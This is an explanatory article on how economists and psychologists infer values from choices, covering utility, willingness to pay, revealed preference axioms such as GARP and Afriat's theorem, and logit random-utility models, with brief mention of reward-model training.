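# Inferring what people value from their choices: revealed preference, choice experiments and conjoint analysis

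## Preference, utility and willingness to pay

For about a century, economists, psychologists and market researchers have developed methods for inferring what people value from what they choose. The data may be real choices, such as purchases, commutes and house moves, or answers to a questionnaire that describes two or three invented products and asks which one the respondent would buy. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much a feature matters to people, often in dollars. Firms use the estimates to design and price products, and governments use them to judge whether a safety rule or a cleaner river is worth its cost. AI developers care about these methods because they train their systems on human choices, such as a person's pick between two answers. The systems also increasingly make choices for people, which requires estimating what those people want.

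### What a single choice shows

A commuter stops at a station café where coffee costs $4 and tea costs $3, and buys the coffee. An observer who knows the prices can conclude that, at that moment, she preferred coffee at $4 to tea at $3 and to buying nothing. The coffee was therefore worth at least $4 to her, and having coffee instead of tea was worth at least $1. These are only minimums, and she might have been willing to pay $9 for the coffee.

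Even this much depends on assumptions about what she was thinking. If she wrongly believed the tea had run out, she wasn't choosing between the two. If the coffee was for a colleague, the ranking may partly reflect the colleague's preferences. One purchase at eight in the morning is also poor evidence of what she would buy at eight in the evening.

Beliefs matter more when the consequences of a choice are further off. A school-leaver who chooses a nursing degree acts on both a forecast of where it will lead and a ranking of the possible outcomes, and many combinations of forecast and ranking would produce the same choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed avoiding such questions by defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006),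 though philosophers and economists still dispute whether preferences are mental states that cause choices or only a summary of the pattern in them. Talk of inferring a preference from a choice loosely assumes the first view, because it treats the preference as something separate from the choice, which the inference could get wrong.

### Preference and utility

A preference is a person's or group's subjective evaluation of one thing compared with another. "She prefers coffee to tea" states a preference, while "she likes coffee" does not because it makes no comparison. In the usual notation, A ≽ B means that the person finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent when both hold.

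Economic theory normally assumes two properties:

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

People violate both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If she were indifferent, any small bonus on one side would settle the matter, but for her it would not. A survey that makes her tick one of two boxes will still record a preference.

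Transitivity can also fail when differences are too small to notice. Suppose a drinker who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. Transitivity would then make her indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she clearly prefers the first.

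The best-known argument that a rational person should nonetheless have transitive preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. She brings A to a dealer, who sells her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and another 10, then A for B and another 10. She leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less, and the dealer could have gone on. The argument assumes that some payment is always worth making for the next swap, however much she has already lost, and critics can fairly doubt that. It also concerns what a rational person would do. Economists have devised tests of whether actual people's choices are consistent.

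If preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a researcher can represent them with a utility function u, which assigns each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. Ignoring prices, the researcher could represent the commuter's preferences with 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for nothing, or with 900, 2 and −5. Any numbers that keep the same order represent her preferences equally well, so the researcher can't conclude from the first set that she likes coffee three times as much as nothing, or that she prefers coffee to tea by as much as she prefers tea to nothing.

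Earlier economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure such amounts accurately and that social scientists should keep to rankings. Economists now start with a person's preferences and use utility numbers only to describe them, so "she maximises utility" just means that she chooses the option she ranks highest.

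A person's choices can reveal more than a ranking if she also chooses among gambles, an approach that Frank Ramsey began in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. Suppose coffee has utility 1, nothing has utility 0, and the commuter is indifferent between getting tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of nothing. If she ranks gambles by their average utility, tea must have utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between options are now meaningful. (In the logit model, the standard statistical model of choice, the spacing comes from how often people pick each option.) Neither method allows utilities to be compared between people, because a utility of 0.7 for the commuter or a stranger only places an option between that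 person's own utilities for nothing and coffee.

### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Money is a more practical measure. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines willingness to pay (WTP) as the most money a person would voluntarily pay for an improvement, and willingness to accept (WTA) as the least they would accept to go without it. Neither definition requires observing utility. Each is the amount that leaves the person indifferent between the money and the improvement.

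The two sums start from different places. Write v(m, q) for the utility of having m dollars and air of quality q, and suppose a policy would raise the quality from q₀ to q₁. Then:

- v(m − WTP, q₁) = v(m, q₀): she pays, gets the clean air, and ends as well off as she was without it.
- v(m + WTA, q₀) = v(m, q₁): she keeps the dirty air and a cheque, and ends as well off as the clean air would have made her.

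A made-up example shows how far apart WTP and WTA can be. Suppose a person has $40,000, and v is her money multiplied by a quality factor, which is 1 for the dirty air and 1.25 for the clean air. Her WTP solves (40,000 − WTP) × 1.25 = 40,000, so it is $8,000. Her WTA solves 40,000 + WTA = 40,000 × 1.25, so it is $10,000. With a much smaller improvement, which raises the factor only to 1.001, her WTP is $39.96 and her WTA is $40, so the two are almost equal.

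Economists generally expect this pattern. According to the EPA guidelines, the difference should be negligible when the sums are small relative to a household's wealth and the good has substitutes. When a good has no substitutes, as with some environmental goods, willingness to accept can far exceed willingness to pay, because a person cannot pay more than she has but can ask for any amount. The choice between the measures then involves a view about rights. Asking a factory's neighbours what they would pay for clean air takes the dirty air as the starting point, while asking what they would accept for putting up with the smoke treats clean air as already theirs.

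Both measures also assume that people will trade money for other things they value. Suppose a parent ranks cars by safety alone and looks at the price only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no finite dollar value for safety describes them, because she would give up all her money for the slightest gain in safety and no discount would make up for the slightest loss. It is hard to say how many people have such preferences, but some respondents to surveys on nature and health may refuse to trade these for money.

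Another limit of WTP is that it depends on how much money a person has. If the person in the example had $400,000 instead of $40,000, her WTP for the same air would rise tenfold to $80,000. This increase would come from her having more money, and it doesn't show that clean air would matter ten times as much to her.

### Real choices and survey answers

Evidence about preferences is either revealed or stated. Revealed preference data record choices with real consequences, such as a commuter's purchase of a coffee or the price a family paid for a house away from the motorway. Stated preference data are survey answers, including choices among hypothetical options. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) describes the stated preference approach as "just asking".

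Economists long distrusted inferring preferences from hypothetical choices. In a 1931 paper, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone asked people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. He then fitted a utility function to the answers. When he presented the work, the economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected from the audience, doubting that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour inside one. In 1942, W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman judged that probably no experiment of this kind could overcome the problem. Economists mostly avoided the method for some forty years.

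Economists returned to surveys partly because market data have gaps. Sales records don't cover products that do not yet exist, or things that aren't sold, such as a cleaner river. Some features also occur together. If every fast car at a dealership is also German and expensive, sales records cannot show which of the three features buyers wanted. A survey can separate them by offering a slow German car and a cheap fast one. The risk, according to Ben-Akiva and colleagues, is that surveys give a picture of consumers that fails to predict what they do in real markets, a worry that dates from the 1930s and has not fully gone away.

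A choice experiment is a study in which people choose among options whose features the researcher varies. Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods, most commonly choice experiments, for estimating how much people value each feature from their judgments of whole products. Economists generally class these studies as stated preference, because respondents don't receive the options they choose. Many people use "revealed preference" more loosely, for anything inferred from choices, including the choices made in these studies.

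| Evidence | Real consequences? | Economists' label |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket till records | Yes | Revealed |
| Survey answers about what the respondent bought last week | Yes, though from memory | Revealed |
| Choices among hypothetical phones in a conjoint study | No | Stated |
| "What is the most you would pay for a cleaner lake?" | No | Stated |
| A choice experiment in which the respondent must buy one of the phones she picked | Yes | Revealed, in the sense of real consequences |

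The last row is hard to classify. Louviere, Flynn and Carson use "revealed preference" only for behaviour that researchers observe in real markets, which would exclude this row. Carson and Louviere (2011), in *A Common Nomenclature for Stated Preference Elicitation Approaches*, say that researchers can run a choice experiment in either setting. They also call both labels "somewhat deceptive", because neither kind of data contains preferences, only information from which researchers may infer them. They would drop the word "conjoint" because it has too many meanings, but market researchers still use it. The statistical methods for the two kinds of data are often identical, so a dollar figure in a published study does not by itself show whether anyone's money was at stake.

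### Three meanings of "what people value"

The word "preference" is usually used for three things that can differ: what a person chooses, what would make her better off, and what she thinks is right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit bowl and takes nothing, though she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. The apple would probably make her evening better, but she thinks it right to leave the last piece for somebody else.

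Revealed preference methods measure the first of these directly, and stated preference surveys measure it almost directly. To infer welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes, from these measurements, an analyst has to assume that people know what their options will bring, make few mistakes, and choose for their own good. The last assumption doesn't hold for the guest, or for anyone who gives to charity even though it leaves her worse off.

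It is also unclear what the analyst would be aiming at. Philosophers identify welfare with material conditions, the satisfaction of a person's wishes, or a state of mind such as happiness, and only the second is a matter of preference in the ordinary sense. Even defenders of the second view usually want to exclude misinformed or malicious wishes, or to ask what the person would want if she were calm and fully informed, which seems hard to work out from what she wants now. According to the encyclopedia, preference cannot be strongly linked to both choice and welfare.

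Government economists adopt the principle of consumer sovereignty, under which the values in a cost-benefit analysis reflect the preferences of the people affected, not those of the analyst or policy maker. The EPA guidelines acknowledge research on inconsistent and irrational behaviour but keep the standard model, on the grounds that the research's implications for welfare are still unsettled. There is a good case for the principle, since the obvious alternative is to let an official decide what is good for other people. But choice data cannot confirm it, because it is a rule about whose judgment counts.

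People's moral views are even harder to infer from their choices. One shopper buys free-range eggs for the hens' welfare and another buys them for the taste, but the sales data show the same purchase. A third believes she ought to buy them but does not. To identify moral convictions from such data, a researcher would need evidence about people's reasons or would have to make assumptions about them. If the researcher then used willingness to pay to measure how strong a conviction was, a rich shopper's would appear stronger than a poor shopper's even if both held it equally strongly.

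## Testing whether choices are consistent

Before fitting a utility function to someone's purchases, a researcher can check whether any such function could fit them. If a shopper picks apples over pears one week and pears over apples the next, and could have afforded either one each week, her choices may not follow a single ranking. The researcher needs only prices and quantities for this check, which grew out of a complaint in the 1930s that demand theory relied on things nobody could observe.

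### Samuelson's proposal

Economists in the 1930s reasoned from indifference curves, which join baskets of goods that a consumer finds equally good. They assumed the curves were shaped so that the more apples a person has, the fewer pears she will give up for another apple. In 1938 Samuelson objected that the only reason to believe this was that it led to plausible predictions about demand, which made the argument circular. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern work. He instead started from what a consumer buys at given prices and income, and derived demand theory from the condition that her purchases do not contradict one another.

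Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favoured utility in the modern sense of a ranking. He rejects the view, held by many economists, that the young Samuelson was a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of utility. Later theorists proved that a consumer whose purchases meet certain consistency conditions behaves exactly like one who maximises a utility function.

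### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Call the shopper's basket in week t xₜ and that week's prices pₜ. The cost of a basket x at those prices is pₜ·x, which means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define two relations:

- xₜ R y ("xₜ is revealed preferred to y") if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·y. She bought xₜ when y cost no more.
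- xₜ P y ("xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to y") if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·y. She bought xₜ when y cost less.

The second relation is stronger because buying y would have left her with money to spare. If y was cheaper than xₜ, she could have bought y and a little more of everything, which she would presumably have liked better than y alone. She chose xₜ instead, so she must rank it strictly above y.

Economists use three consistency conditions:

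- The weak axiom (WARP), from Samuelson: if she buys one basket when she could have had a different one, she never buys the second when she could have had the first. In symbols, if xₜ R xₛ and the baskets differ, then xₛ R xₜ is false.
- The strong axiom (SARP), which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950: the same holds for chains of any length. There is no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ R x₁ in which each basket differs from the next.
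- The generalized axiom (GARP), which allows ties: there is no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ that ends with xₖ P x₁.

Suppose apples cost $2 a kilo and pears $1, and a shopper buys 4 kilos of apples and 1 of pears. The next week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys 1 kilo of apples and 4 of pears. In the notation above, p₁ = (2, 1), x₁ = (4, 1), p₂ = (1, 2) and x₂ = (1, 4).

| | Cost of x₁ = (4, 1) | Cost of x₂ = (1, 4) | She buys |
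|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (2, 1) | $9 | $6 | x₁ |
| Week 2, prices (1, 2) | $6 | $9 | x₂ |

Each week she spends $9 when she could have bought the other basket for $6, so x₁ P x₂ and x₂ P x₁. Her choices break all three axioms. If more fruit is always better, a utility function that fitted her choices would have to rank each basket above the other. Her behaviour is strange because both times she buys mostly the fruit that has become expensive.

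With three goods, a shopper's choices can be consistent in every two-way comparison and still form a cycle. Suppose she buys one kilo of fruit a week for $2. In the first week she buys apples, when pears cost $1 a kilo and plums $3. In the second she buys pears, when plums cost $1 and apples $3. In the third she buys plums, when apples cost $1 and pears $3. Her choices reveal a preference for apples over pears, pears over plums, and plums over apples. No two of these choices contradict each other, so she satisfies WARP, but the cycle violates SARP and GARP. Such cycles need at least three goods. With two, a version of WARP that allows ties is equivalent to GARP.

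SARP is stricter than GARP about indifference. A shopper who doesn't care about brands might buy one bag of sugar on Monday and a rival brand at the same price on Tuesday. Her choices violate SARP, which requires a single best basket for every budget, but they satisfy GARP because the bag she passed up was never cheaper than the one she bought.

### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that a researcher knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price and income. Real records contain a limited number of purchases. Sydney Afriat dealt with that case in 1967, and Hal Varian, who gave GARP its name, published a clearer treatment in 1982. In the theorem, a utility function fits the data if the basket bought each week has at least as much utility as any other basket the shopper could have afforded. Afriat proved that these statements are equivalent:

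1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. Some utility function fits them for which every basket has a slightly different one that she would like better.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them.

The second statement excludes constant utility functions, which would fit every possible record because a person indifferent between all baskets could buy anything. The fourth describes what economists call a well-behaved function, in which utility has no sudden jumps, rises with the quantity of any good and is concave, which means roughly that each extra kilo adds no more than the last. Since the second statement implies the fourth, any record that fits a function allowed by the second statement also fits a well-behaved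 one. No record of this kind could therefore show that a shopper's true utility function was not concave.

The inequalities in the third statement have an economic meaning, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain. The number uₜ is the utility of the basket she bought in week t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar that week. Basket xₛ can beat basket xₜ by at most its extra cost in week t, converted into utility at λₜ per dollar. For the shopper above, each basket costs $3 less than the other in the week she buys the other, so the inequalities are:

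- u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁
- u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. No well-behaved function fits.

Now suppose that she had bought the baskets in the opposite weeks, so that x₁ = (1, 4) and x₂ = (4, 1). She would have spent $6 each time, and the other basket would have cost $9 and been out of reach. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂, which are easy to satisfy. Afriat also gave a recipe for turning the numbers into a utility function:

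U(x) = the smallest, over all weeks t, of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ).

With u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the utility of a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears is the smaller of 2a + b − 6 and a + 2b − 6. Both of her baskets score 0. Any basket she could have afforded in week 1 has 2a + b ≤ 6, so it scores 0 or less, and the same reasoning works for week 2.

This function is only one of many that fit the data equally well. Setting u₂ to 1 gives another, which ranks the basket with more apples first, while setting u₁ to 1 instead ranks the basket with more pears first. Since the shopper never chose between the two, we can't tell from the data which she prefers. Any relabelling of the numbers that keeps their order also fits. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, concludes that a single best estimate of utility is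 not useful here, and that researchers should work with the whole set of functions that fit. A larger record can shrink that set, particularly if prices vary a lot, but will not reduce it to one function.

The theorem also assumes that people can buy goods in any quantity. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a child with $3 buys a toy car for $3 when a ball costs $2. The next day the car costs $2 and the ball costs $3, and she buys the ball. She violates GARP, but if she likes the toys equally and has no use for a spare dollar, both choices were as good as any she could have made. If she could spend the dollar on something divisible, such as loose sweets, GARP would be a fair test again.

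### Measuring how inconsistent someone is

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who overlooks a saving of one cent can fail it, as can one who wastes half her budget. Violations are very common in real data, so researchers usually report how large they are. The most popular measure is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index.

The index is calculated by counting fewer comparisons as evidence of a preference. For a number e between 0 and 1, the basket xₜ counts as revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost no more than e times what she spent. At e = 1, this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, fewer comparisons count, which removes contradictions. The index is the highest e at which the choices satisfy GARP (or, in some cases, the limit just below which they do).

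For the shopper who spent $9 when the other basket cost $6, the contradiction remains as long as 9e is greater than 6. At e = 6/9 both comparisons become ties, which GARP allows, so her index is 2/3.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret the shortfall from 1 as wasted spending. At an index of 2/3, some utility function rates each basket she bought at least as highly as anything that cost $6 or less that week. Any such function must rate the two baskets as equally good, so each week she paid $9 for something no better than what she could have had for $6. By that ranking, she wasted a third of her money. A trader could in principle collect the wasted money, much as the dealer did from the stamp collector. If the two sets of prices kept alternating, he could buy each basket in the week it cost $6 and sell it to her in the week she paid $9, making $6 for every $18 she spent.

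One large contradiction can lower the index even if every other choice is consistent, and many small ones may hardly affect it. Some researchers therefore also report the largest number of a person's choices that are consistent with one another, which for this shopper is one out of two.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

A good consistency score means little if almost any set of choices would earn one. Suppose prices stay the same while a shopper's fruit budget rises from $9 to $18. If she spends the whole budget each time, she cannot violate GARP whatever she buys, because her second basket would have cost more than her first budget. Household records often roughly follow this pattern, since incomes tend to grow over time and relative prices may change only slightly.

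In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a test as the probability that a person choosing at random would fail it. The random chooser is equally likely to pick any basket on the budget line, which is the set of baskets that cost exactly the whole budget.

The two-week fruit test is weak because eight out of nine shoppers choosing at random would pass it. With $9 to spend, a shopper contradicts herself only if she buys more than 3 kilos of apples in week 1 and more than 3 kilos of pears in week 2. She can buy up to 4.5 kilos of the expensive fruit each week, so a random choice exceeds 3 kilos one time in three. The chance that this happens in both weeks is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

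Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called predictive success, which takes this into account by subtracting the share of random choosers who would pass from the share of real people who do. If 95% of real shoppers passed the fruit test, its predictive success would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, so the theory would have predicted hardly anything. But uniformly random choice is only one kind of irrational behaviour. Someone who buys the same basket every week out of habit, without looking at the prices, will pass however powerful the test is.

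### A large test in the Netherlands

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested the consistency of choices made by 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions about dividing points between a blue and a red account. The computer would pay out only one of the accounts, with each equally likely, so an unequal division was a gamble.

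Each of the 25 rounds had a new, randomly drawn budget line. On the sample line in the instructions, a participant could choose 20 blue points and 41 red ones, 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, or any other combination on the line. Giving up one point in one account added more than one point to the other, and the rate of exchange changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round, and the participant received €0.25 for each point earned in it.

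These budget lines crossed each other often enough to make the test demanding. When Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, every one of them violated GARP, so the power was 1. The participants did much better than the random choosers but were far from perfect:

| Group | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|
| Simulated random choosers | 0.659 |
| All participants | 0.881 |
| Aged 16–34 | 0.920 |
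| Aged 65 and over | 0.843 |
| Low education | 0.863 |
| High education | 0.899 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month | 0.856 |
| Household income of €5,000 a month or more | 0.901 |

Only 22.8% of participants had no violations, which gives a predictive success of about 0.23. Another 22.4% had some violations but scored above 0.95. Varian once suggested that threshold for treating someone as close enough to consistent, though there is no natural cut-off. On average, a participant's largest consistent set contained about 22 of the 25 choices, so most people's decisions were mostly consistent. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 decisions, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley had an average score of 0.954.

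The researchers then compared the scores with wealth. In their main analysis of 517 households, they used the score of the person who handled the household's finances and controlled for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. Households with a score one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, and estimates across the main analyses ranged from 15% to 19%. People with higher scores were also more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law heavily favoured.

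This link could reflect something other than decision-making skill, such as patience or higher past income. Choi and colleagues controlled for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan, and the estimate barely changed. It fell somewhat when they added a short test of people's tendency to reflect before answering, but that test was only weakly correlated with the consistency score (0.19). The result suggests that the game measured an ability that matters outside it. However, the estimate is rather imprecise, and the link is still a correlation, so some unmeasured trait could make people both more consistent and wealthier.

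People can violate GARP for different reasons. They may miscalculate or click in the wrong place. They may use a rule of thumb that works for some budgets and not for others. Random choice models allow for such errors by treating part of each choice as chance. Something that matters to people may also have changed between decisions without the researcher seeing it. In the second week of the fruit example, the shopper may have had a guest who loved pears. Household purchases raise a similar problem because they combine the choices of several people. Two partners with consistent but different tastes who take turns shopping could produce the contradiction in the example. Economists have often rejected the hypothesis that households choose like a single person, and many now model household choices as a bargain between members.

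### What passing shows

If a person's choices satisfy GARP, they could have come from maximising some utility function. A person who follows a simple habit, without calculating anything, can also make choices that satisfy GARP. Choi and colleagues point out that the ranking a researcher infers from such habitual choices may not be the person's true ranking.

Passing the test also does not show that what a participant appears to maximise is good for her. If she puts every point in the blue account in all 25 rounds, her choices are perfectly consistent with caring only about blue points, and her efficiency index is 1. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever she could get more points in the red account than in the blue, putting everything in red would have given her the same chance of a larger prize. Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants chose in roughly this way, almost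 always going to the same end of the line.

To catch such choices, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's 25 decisions, with the colours swapped. Someone who cares only about money and chance should be just as happy with the mirrored choices, so the combined set should also be consistent. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This stricter test relies on the researchers' own judgment that the colour of an account should not matter, because GARP puts no limits on what a person may want.

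Consistency tests can also be applied to machines. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem to work out from an adversary's radar signals whether the radar is adapting them to maximise some objective. A perfect score would not be evidence that the radar's choices were good for the radar.

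## Estimating utility from noisy choices

Suppose coffee and tea cost the same, and a commuter buys coffee on 80 mornings out of 100 and tea on the other 20. GARP allows this pattern only if she is indifferent between the two drinks, but indifference wouldn't explain why she buys coffee four times as often. A researcher can use a random choice model to estimate the difference in utility between the drinks from that ratio.

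### From Thurstone to McFadden

Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927 while studying how people compare physical stimuli. He supposed that a person comparing two things draws a value for each from a bell curve centered on that thing's average value, then picks the one with the higher draw. Let v be the average value and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. The chance that she picks coffee over tea is then Φ((v_coffee − v_tea)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If she picks coffee 80% of the time, coffee's average value is 0.84σ higher than tea's.

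In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started instead from a rule about choice probabilities, that the odds between two options do not change when a third is added or removed. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total. If the weights are 6 for coffee, 3 for tea and 1 for buying nothing, the commuter chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If she has to buy a drink, she chooses coffee 67% of the time and tea 33%, so the odds are still two to one.

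The economist Daniel McFadden gave these models an economic basis in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, circulated in 1972 and published in 1974. Psychologists had treated a person's choices as inherently random. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden instead assumed that each person picks what she likes best, and that the randomness comes from what the researcher cannot see. For example, the researcher may not know that one commuter slept badly or that another dislikes the café's milk.

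The two interpretations lead to the same formulas. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that observing one person whose utility changes from day to day is formally equivalent to drawing people at random from a population whose utilities are fixed but differ from person to person. If 60% of a café's sales are coffee, the total doesn't show whether every customer switches between drinks or 60% of them always buy coffee. To find out, the researcher needs several choices from each customer.

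Even people with different tastes cannot together produce every set of choice frequencies. Suppose people choose between two fruits at a time, and 80% pick apples over pears, 80% pears over plums, and 80% plums over apples. Any one person's ranking can agree with at most two of those three choices, so the shares cannot add up to more than 200%. These add up to 240%, so no mix of people with consistent rankings could have produced them. McFadden and Richter extended this reasoning to any number of options, giving economists a counterpart of GARP for choice frequencies. In 1976 McFadden considered a full check impractical for more than a few options.

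### How the Gumbel assumption gives the logit formula

A random utility model splits the utility of option i into two parts:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

Vᵢ is the part of utility Uᵢ the researcher can relate to recorded features, and εᵢ (the "noise") is everything else that affects the choice. The person picks the option with the highest U. V is usually a weighted sum, such as V = β₁ × fare + β₂ × minutes, and the researcher wants to estimate the weights, or coefficients, β₁ and β₂. In conjoint analysis, the part-worths play this role.

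To turn this into probabilities, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the noise. The logit model assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another and that each follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The curve looks like a bell with a longer tail on the right. For the commuter's three options, the derivation goes as follows:

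1. Suppose the noise term for coffee happens to equal x. Coffee beats tea if tea's noise term is below x + V_coffee − V_tea. Under the Gumbel formula, the probability of this is exp(−e^(−x) × e^(V_tea − V_coffee)).
2. The probability that coffee beats buying nothing has the same form. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability that coffee beats both is the product of the two, which is exp(−e^(−x) × [e^(V_tea − V_coffee) + e^(V_nothing − V_coffee)]).
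3. Since x could have been any number, average this over all values of x, weighting each by its Gumbel density, e^(−x) × exp(−e^(−x)). The result is the integral of e^(−x) × exp(−e^(−x) × S) over all x, where S = 1 + e^(V_tea − V_coffee) + e^(V_nothing − V_coffee).
4. Substitute s = e^(−x). The integral becomes that of e^(−sS) for s from 0 to infinity, which is 1/S.
5. Multiply the top and bottom of 1/S by e^(V_coffee):

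P(coffee) = e^(V_coffee) / (e^(V_coffee) + e^(V_tea) + e^(V_nothing))

This is Luce's formula with e^V as the weight. Utilities of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give weights of 6, 3 and 1, and therefore the 60%, 30% and 10% above. Bierlaire derives the formula differently in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, by replacing all the alternatives to coffee with a single option whose utility is ln(e^(V_tea) + e^(V_nothing)). With only two options, the logit formula is also called the Bradley-Terry model, which AI developers use to train reward models.

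McFadden proved that if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, only the Gumbel distribution gives Luce's formula. The Gumbel's appeal is mostly practical, because with normal noise, as in Thurstone's model, the probabilities for three or more options have no simple formula. In 1976 McFadden judged that calculating them for more than four options was too slow for routine use.

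### Finding the coefficients that fit best

Researchers usually estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. They start with a guess, use the logit formula to calculate the probability of each observed choice, and multiply these probabilities. Then they adjust the guess until the product is as large as possible. In practice, a computer adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of thousands of probabilities is too small for it to handle.

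For the commuter who bought coffee on 80 mornings out of 100, we need to estimate only the utility gap between coffee and tea. A gap of 1 implies a 73% chance of coffee each morning, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. The best estimate is ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39, which implies exactly 80%. Her record of purchases is about 3.6 times as probable at that value as at a gap of 1, and about 14 times as probable as at a gap of 2.

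If she had bought coffee every morning, a larger utility gap would always have fitted her choices slightly better, so the estimate would have grown without limit. The method can measure the gap only if people sometimes choose the option they usually reject.

### The zero and scale of utility

Adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves the logit probabilities unchanged, because only differences in utility matter. This is true of every random utility model, so researchers fix the zero themselves, often by assigning a utility of 0 to buying nothing. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) notes that even adding a random amount doesn't affect choices if every option gets the same amount. For example, if a commuter's good mood raises her enjoyment of every option equally, she will still choose the same one.

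The scale of the noise causes more trouble. The general Gumbel formula is exp(−e^(−μx)), where a larger μ means less noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance as π²/(6μ²). The choice probabilities depend on μ multiplied by V, so doubling every coefficient has the same effect as halving the standard deviation of the noise. As μ approaches zero, people choose every option equally often. As μ grows, they almost always choose the option with the highest V. Since the data reveal only the product, software normally sets μ to 1. Bierlaire warns that the parameter still exists.

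This is why researchers cannot compare raw coefficients from two groups. Suppose one group of commuters answers a survey in a quiet office, and another answers it on a crowded platform:

| | Office | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient per dollar of fare | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Coefficient per minute of travel | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Share choosing a bus that is $2 cheaper and 5 minutes slower | 65% | 57% |
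| Extra minutes worth accepting to save $1 | 5 | 5 |

The office group's coefficients on money and time are both twice as large, but the two groups may have identical preferences, with the platform group answering less carefully. The platform group's choices could also be noisier because more features that the survey left out, such as crowding, matter to that group. The last row can be compared between groups because it is a ratio of two coefficients, so the scale cancels. The scale also cancels when researchers divide by the price coefficient to estimate willingness to pay. Different ratios would have been evidence of different tastes, since a change in the noise alone shifts all the coefficients in proportion.

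Logit utilities therefore contain more information than a ranking, but they are measured relative to the amount of noise in a person's choices. A gap of 1 between two options means the person picks the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other. That gap could reflect a mild preference in someone who chooses carefully, or a strong preference in someone who doesn't.

### The red bus and the blue bus

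Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. A sensible forecast is that half still drive and a quarter take each bus. The logit model instead predicts that a third of commuters choose each option, which means a third of drivers switch to a bus. The car and the red bus started with equal shares, IIA keeps their ratio the same after the blue bus is added, and the two buses are equally attractive, so all three shares must be equal.

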